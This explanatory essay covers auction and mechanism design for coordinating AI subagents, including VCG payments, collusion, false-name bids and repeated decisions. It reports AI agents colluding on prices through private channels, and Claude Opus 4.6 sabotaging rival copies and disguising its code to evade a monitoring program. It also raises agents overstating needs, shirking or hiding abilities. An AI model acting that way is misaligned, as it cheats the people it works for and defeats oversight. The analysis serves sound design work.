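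On a research task with several competing publishers, the market succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same small model. A larger model working alone reached 78.8% at ten times the market's cost. But the market's success rate fell to 40% with a different method for learning to bid. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the market did about as well as the single small agent (85.0% against 84.8%) but cost eight times as much. Most of that cost came from a central language model that scored how useful each agent would be at the next step. The bids depended on those scores, so the scoring may explain part of the market's success on the research task.

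### What the platform takes out of the agents' hands

The four designs ask for different private facts, and the tests allowed different amounts of lying.

| Design | What participants report | What the platform estimates or fixes | Who set the bids in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMAS | Clients: the value of a match | Quality, delay and cost | Scripts, some of them dishonest |
| Error-aware auction | Providers: a score combining cost and chance of acceptance | The verdict on the answer | Predictors with no strategy |
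| STAR | Providers: cost per unit of work | Workloads, eligibility and cost distributions | Simulated honest providers |
| Sequential auctions | Agents: the value of the unfinished task | How useful each agent would be | Networks trained to make a profit, or software that enforced honesty |

No language model chose its own bid in these tests, so mistakes like Claude Sonnet 5's underbidding in a reworded auction could not appear. An owner could also avoid such mistakes in practice by having an ordinary program bid, but the program would still need accurate estimates of the agent's costs and abilities.

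An agent can't misreport a fact that the platform estimates, but it may be able to influence the estimate. IEMAS updates its predictions after every answer, so an agent could work carefully until its predicted quality was high and then put in less effort. STAR doesn't measure quality once a provider is eligible for a step, so the provider could save money by doing the step badly and still receive the same payment for that workflow. Both designs would need the audits described earlier. The error-aware auction pays according to a verdict on the answer, which gives providers a reason to do good work but also to please the evaluator.

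The clearest figures on the cost of truthfulness come from STAR's tests with strongly differing cost distributions. When the coordinator chose the cheapest assignment, the work cost 0.476 and the providers received 0.992. Under STAR, the work cost 0.564 and the providers received 0.694. STAR thus raised the cost of the work by 18% but cut the providers' profit by three-quarters.

Providers would make some of that profit even without a truthful auction, because they would inflate their bids if they were paid what they bid. In the earlier auction between Alice and Bob, the seller's average revenue was the same under both rules. STAR's tests don't show how much truthfulness adds to the cost of AI workflows, because they don't include a comparison with a first-price auction in which providers bid strategically.

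A coordinator can also post prices instead of collecting bids. In Lovén and colleagues' simulations, the auction market did better than posted prices under medium load. Under high load, prices that responded to demand did better than the auction in four of six settings.

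## What if subagents collude, use several identities or report repeatedly?

When truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, an agent can't gain by lying on its own in a single decision. VCG payments can still fail to deter lying when two agents coordinate their lies, when one agent uses several identities, or when a report affects later tasks.

### Collusion

In the four-design example, B wins when everyone is honest, and the speed and cost agents pay 2 and 1. If these two agents each claim that B is worth 20 to them, B still wins, but it would now win even if either one were absent, so neither pays anything.

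Each agent's lie removes the other agent's payment, not its own. If only the speed agent exaggerated, it would still pay 2, while the cost agent would pay nothing. But once both have agreed to exaggerate, neither can gain by backing out. A price cartel is harder to sustain because each member can win customers by undercutting the rest.

Here the coordinator loses 3 points because of the lie, but the decision stays the same. A joint lie can also change the decision. Suppose the speed and cost agents each value A at 5 and B at 6, and A should win by 20 to 18. If both claim that B is worth 20, B wins and they pay nothing, so each gains 1 and welfare falls by 2. An agent that tried this alone would pay 3.

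Agents can also collude by understating their values. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example that works for two machine hours. One agent values the morning hour at 10 and the evening hour at 9, the other has the opposite values, and each values the pair at 18. If both are honest, each gets its favorite hour and pays 8. If each reports a value of zero for the other's favorite, they get the same hours and pay nothing.

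A rule is group-strategyproof if no group can misreport in a way that helps at least one member and harms none. VCG is not group-strategyproof, but the median rule for setting a time limit is. To raise the median from 5 hours, some agent that wants 5 hours or less would have to claim to want more than 5, and it would end up with a limit it likes less.

Agents can still manipulate the median with bribes. In the earlier example, if the limit were 9 hours instead of 5, the third agent would gain 12 points and the second would lose 4. The third agent could give the second 5 points in exchange for claiming 9, and both would gain.

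### Several identities

An agent can also collude with itself by using several identities. Suppose the security agent registers as two agents, and each claims that design A is worth 6 and the other designs are worth 0.

| Security agent's reports | Winner | Total payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest report | B | 0 | 6 |
| One report that A is worth 12 | A | 5 | 5 |
| Two reports that A is worth 6 | A | 0 | 10 |

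The Clarke payment depends on what would happen if one identity left. A would still win, by 16 to 15, so neither identity pays.

An agent with a hidden reason to want D could get it for free in the same way, by having two identities each claim that D is worth 16. The trick is risky if a rival tries it too. If one owner's two identities each claim 1,000 for A and a rival's two identities each claim 900 for B, A wins and the first owner owes about 1,600.

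Yokoo and colleagues call a mechanism false-name-proof if an agent always does best by reporting honestly under a single name, even when it could use several. A second-price auction of one item is false-name-proof, because bidding under a second name can raise the price but can't lower it. A VCG auction of several items may not be. Suppose an agent values each of two machine hours at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival values the pair at 12 and a single hour at nothing. If the agent bids under one name, it pays 12 for both hours. If it bids 7 for each hour under a separate name, it pays 5 + 5 = 10.

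No change to the payments can fully solve this problem. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of several items always produces the highest welfare. Their proof can be illustrated with a rival that values the two hours together at 11 and either hour alone at nothing.

1. Suppose one agent values only the morning hour, at 10, and another values only the evening hour, at 10. They should win. The morning agent should still win if its value were anything above 1, so a truthful auction can't charge it more than 1. The same is true for the evening agent.
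2. Now suppose a single agent values each hour at 10 and both at 20. It should win both. It could pose as the two agents in step 1 and pay at most 2, so the auction can't charge it more than 2 under its own name.
3. Finally, suppose the single agent values each hour at 5 and both at 10. The rival should win. But the agent could report the values in step 2 and get both hours for at most 2, so honesty isn't its best choice. ∎

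VCG remains false-name-proof when the items are substitutes for every agent, which means that raising the price of one item never reduces demand for another. Identical machine hours meet this condition if each extra hour is worth no more than the last, but two subtasks that are useful only together do not.

### What false-name-proofness costs

The simplest false-name-proof auction sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. With m items, this can yield as little as 1/m of the highest possible welfare. In *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000) designed a more flexible auction that did better in simulations.

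Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) prove in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* that, under fairly mild conditions, no deterministic false-name-proof auction of m tasks can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the maximum possible welfare. With nine tasks, the limit is one-fifth. Suppose one agent values three tasks together at 10, and three others want one task each, which they value at just under 10, 5 and 5. The small agents would create almost twice as much welfare, but the auction has to give the tasks to the large one. Otherwise, if the agent with a value of almost 10 faced the large agent alone, it could win by inventing the other two.

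It may therefore be better to keep VCG and tolerate some false names. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, show that the damage is limited when items don't gain much value from being combined. Let α be the largest factor by which an item's added value can grow as an agent gets more items. If one agent uses false names, any equilibrium under VCG yields at least

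1/(1 + α)

of the highest welfare. With nine tasks and an α of 2, this is a third, while the false-name-proof auctions they examined can yield as little as a ninth.

In one of their examples, a company values one broadband license at $1 billion and two at $8 billion, so α is 7. A rival values either license, or both together, at $4 billion. The rival can win both for $2 billion by bidding under two names and claiming under each that a different license is worth $8 billion. This halves welfare, although the formula alone guarantees only that an eighth of it will remain.

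The guarantee covers auctions in which agents win separate items, but not a shared decision like the choice among four designs, where an agent using two identities could get a worthless option chosen.

### Copies of the same model

Yokoo and colleagues worried about bidders with several e-mail addresses. AI agents are even easier to multiply because, as Anthropic notes, an agent can be copied or given a new purpose at will. Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for a branch of their code.

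Such agents might arrive at the same false report without exchanging messages. The speed and cost agents would each only have to notice that they lose nothing by exaggerating B's value while B is winning, and that both gain if both exaggerate.

In August 2026, Anthropic published pricing experiments that show how readily agents collude. Three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. Normally, sellers in this position undercut one another until little profit is left. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

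When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion, but competition would also lead identical sellers to the same price. The strength of the evidence depends on how far that price was above cost, which is missing from Anthropic's account. The agents also set their own prices rather than bidding in a VCG auction. Still, a coordinator that holds repeated auctions has good reason not to publish the bids.

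Similarity can also undermine cooperation. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. Although the agents could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### What identity control can do

A coordinator that starts all its own subagents knows how many there are and can refuse reports from any other agent. If subagents can start further subagents, the coordinator can let only those it started itself vote or bid. When agents come from outside, it can group them by owner and calculate one payment for each group. The security agent's two identities would then pay 5 in total, the same as one agent that claimed 12.

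Grouping also prevents collusion between agents with the same owner. If the speed and cost agents count as one bidder, they pay 4 when B wins, because A would have won without them and the security agent values A at 10 and B at 6. Exaggerating can't reduce this payment, which depends only on the security agent's report.

Identity control doesn't stop separate owners from colluding. Grouping their agents because they run on the same model would be a mistake, since the owners' interests may conflict. An owner may also use several companies or accounts to hide that it controls multiple agents. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta mention a 2007 proposal by Vincent Conitzer to make a mechanism false-name-proof by verifying the identities of only some participants.

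The coordinator also has to make sure that a report comes from the agent named on it. Yokoo and colleagues assume that a bidder can invent names but can't impersonate a real rival, but AI agents may try to impersonate one another. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Some sabotaged the others and disguised their own code as another agent's. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript one so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

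### When a good report raises later demands

An agent that reports honestly may get a worse deal on later tasks. In the earlier reverse auction, three agents could do a task at costs of 3, 5 and 9, and the cheapest received 5. Suppose the coordinator then stops holding auctions and offers the winner its reported cost for each of ten more tasks. An honest agent earns 2 on the first task and nothing after that. If it had reported a cost of 4.90, it would still have won and received 5, and then earned 1.90 on each later task, for a total of 21.

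A subagent that finishes a job with 1,000 tokens may get only 1,000 for the next one, which gives it a reason to waste tokens or overstate what it needs. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The classic example is a factory manager in a planned economy who hides the factory's capacity because planners raise its target after every good year.

A believable promise not to reuse past reports would help here too. A subagent created for a single task has no future interests of its own to protect, though its owner may still want it to hide its abilities.

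Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) point out in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* that a principal's ability to commit is crucial when it wants to maximize its own revenue. But under their mechanism, a coordinator that wants to maximize welfare only has to commit to the current period's payments.

### Payments for a series of decisions

Repetition weakens the guarantee of honesty even if the coordinator keeps its promises. A rival could plan to send nonsense tomorrow if the security agent is honest today, in which case honesty might not be the security agent's best choice. Honesty is a dominant strategy only if it is best even against such a rival, so mechanisms for repeated decisions usually provide a weaker guarantee.

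The dynamic pivot mechanism extends the Clarke payment to harm that occurs later. In each period, agents report what they currently know, and the coordinator chooses the decision a that is best for everyone, now and in the future. Let W₋ᵢ be the highest total value that the others could expect from now on without agent i, and let W′₋ᵢ be the same from the next period on, after decision a. If a point next period is worth δ points now, agent i pays

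W₋ᵢ − [Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) + δW′₋ᵢ].

Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate this with a machine that does one job at a time. Suppose three agents' jobs are worth 10, 7 and 4, and each hour of delay reduces a job's value by 10%. In the earlier auction of a single hour, the first agent paid 7 because the others missed out. Now it only delays them by an hour. Without the first agent, the other two would get 7 + 0.9 × 4 = 10.6. The delay reduces that by 10%, so the first agent pays 1.06. The second agent later pays 0.40 for delaying the third, and the third pays nothing.

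If the second agent claimed a value of 11 to go first, it would pay 1.36 and gain 5.64. By waiting its turn, it gains 0.9 × (7 − 0.40) = 5.94.

The proof resembles the one for a single decision. An agent's payoff from today on equals everyone's expected welfare minus W₋ᵢ, a term the agent can't affect. So if the others report honestly, honesty is its best choice whatever has happened so far and whatever the others know now. Bergemann and Välimäki call this periodic ex post incentive compatibility. It is weaker than dominance because it relies on the others' honesty, and an agent may regret an honest report after learning something later.

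The mechanism never costs the coordinator money, and no agent has a reason to leave. It also works when agents can learn a resource's value only by using it. The coordinator may then give an hour to an agent with a lower expected value, because a trial could show that the resource is worth much more to that agent. But the proof assumes that the agents' private information is statistically independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

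The dynamic pivot mechanism's payments leave a surplus with the coordinator. Athey and Segal's *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013) balances the payments so that all the money stays among the agents. It extends d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's approach to repeated decisions, and as in their approach, honesty is best only on average. Honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best at every stage given its beliefs and the others' strategies. This guarantee is weaker than the dynamic pivot mechanism's because it requires agents to have correct beliefs about what the others know.

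*A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) argues that Athey and Segal's balanced mechanism isn't robust, especially with three or more agents. An earlier paper by Csóka calls the mechanism very vulnerable to collusion and warns that agents may more plausibly settle into other equilibria with lower welfare.

### Projects with hidden work and luck

That earlier paper, *Efficient Teamwork* (Csóka, 2015), deals with projects in which the coordinator can see only results, such as whether a task succeeded, and not agents' abilities, effort, costs or luck.

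In its main example, a project is worth 20 if two tasks both succeed and nothing otherwise. Two agents apply for the first task. A steady agent can complete it at a cost of 6. A flexible agent can complete it at a cost of 7, or stop partway at a total cost of 1. Two more agents, called late and early, apply for the second task, and each has a 50% chance of success. The late agent costs 3 and learns only at the end whether it has succeeded, while the early agent costs 4 and learns at the start. The table shows the expected welfare of each pair.

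| | Late agent | Early agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 1 | 0 |
| Flexible agent | 0 | 2 |

The best pair is the two more expensive agents, because the flexible agent can stop if the early one fails. But this works only if the early agent promptly reports what happened.

The coordinator pays each agent its reported cost plus the welfare it adds compared with the best pair that excludes it. That added welfare is 1 for each agent. When an agent reports good or bad luck, the coordinator also adds the resulting change in the project's expected value to that agent's payment. The early agent's success raises the expected value from 2 to 9, and its failure lowers it to −5, so the agent receives 4 + 1 + 7 = 12 if it succeeds and owes 2 if it fails (4 + 1 − 7 = −2).

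If it had claimed a 90% chance of success, its bonus would have risen from 1 to 6.60, but the payments for luck would have cost it 5.60 on average, so it would have gained nothing. Falsely reporting success wouldn't work either, because it has to deliver the result.

Csóka notes that dominant strategies are impossible in this setting and proves a slightly weaker property, quasi-dominant equilibrium. Each participant has a strategy that guarantees it a certain expected payoff whatever the others do, and these guaranteed payoffs add up to the highest possible welfare. Participants don't need beliefs about one another, but a different strategy might do better if the others behave in particular ways.

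This version doesn't resist collusion. Csóka also describes a version that does. In it, agents make offers and the coordinator accepts the combination with the best guaranteed result for itself. Since agents can add a profit margin to their offers, the coordinator may not choose the best team. Both versions assume that each agent is the first to learn of its own good or bad luck, and that agents affect one another only through events that the coordinator can verify.

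### Learning the payments

The coordinator may not know how today's decisions will affect later ones, and agents may not know what something is worth until they have used it. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns VCG payments in this situation. The environment never resets, so a lying bidder could put it in a bad state for many rounds.

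The algorithm keeps the same allocation policy for a stretch of rounds, then updates its estimates and prices. At the start of each stretch, it charges nothing until the effects of the previous policy have faded. Calculating the payments also requires an estimate of what would have happened without each bidder, although the algorithm never excludes a bidder to find out. Instead, it gives every possible allocation some chance in every state, which collects data on options it would otherwise not try.

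If the coordinator knew the environment and agents submitted complete valuations in advance, honesty would be a dominant strategy for maximizing an agent's long-run average payoff. The guarantee is much weaker when the coordinator has to learn from repeated reports. As long as the other agents' way of bidding doesn't change over time, then with high probability lying can't raise an agent's average payoff in the limit, though it can over any finite number of rounds.

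Learning is also slow. If all bidders are honest and the coordinator knows the number of rounds T in advance, the total welfare loss grows roughly as T^(2/3), so halving the average loss per round takes about eight times as many rounds. The proof assumes that any state can follow any other in a single step with at least some minimum probability, which rules out lasting damage such as losing a database that has no backup.
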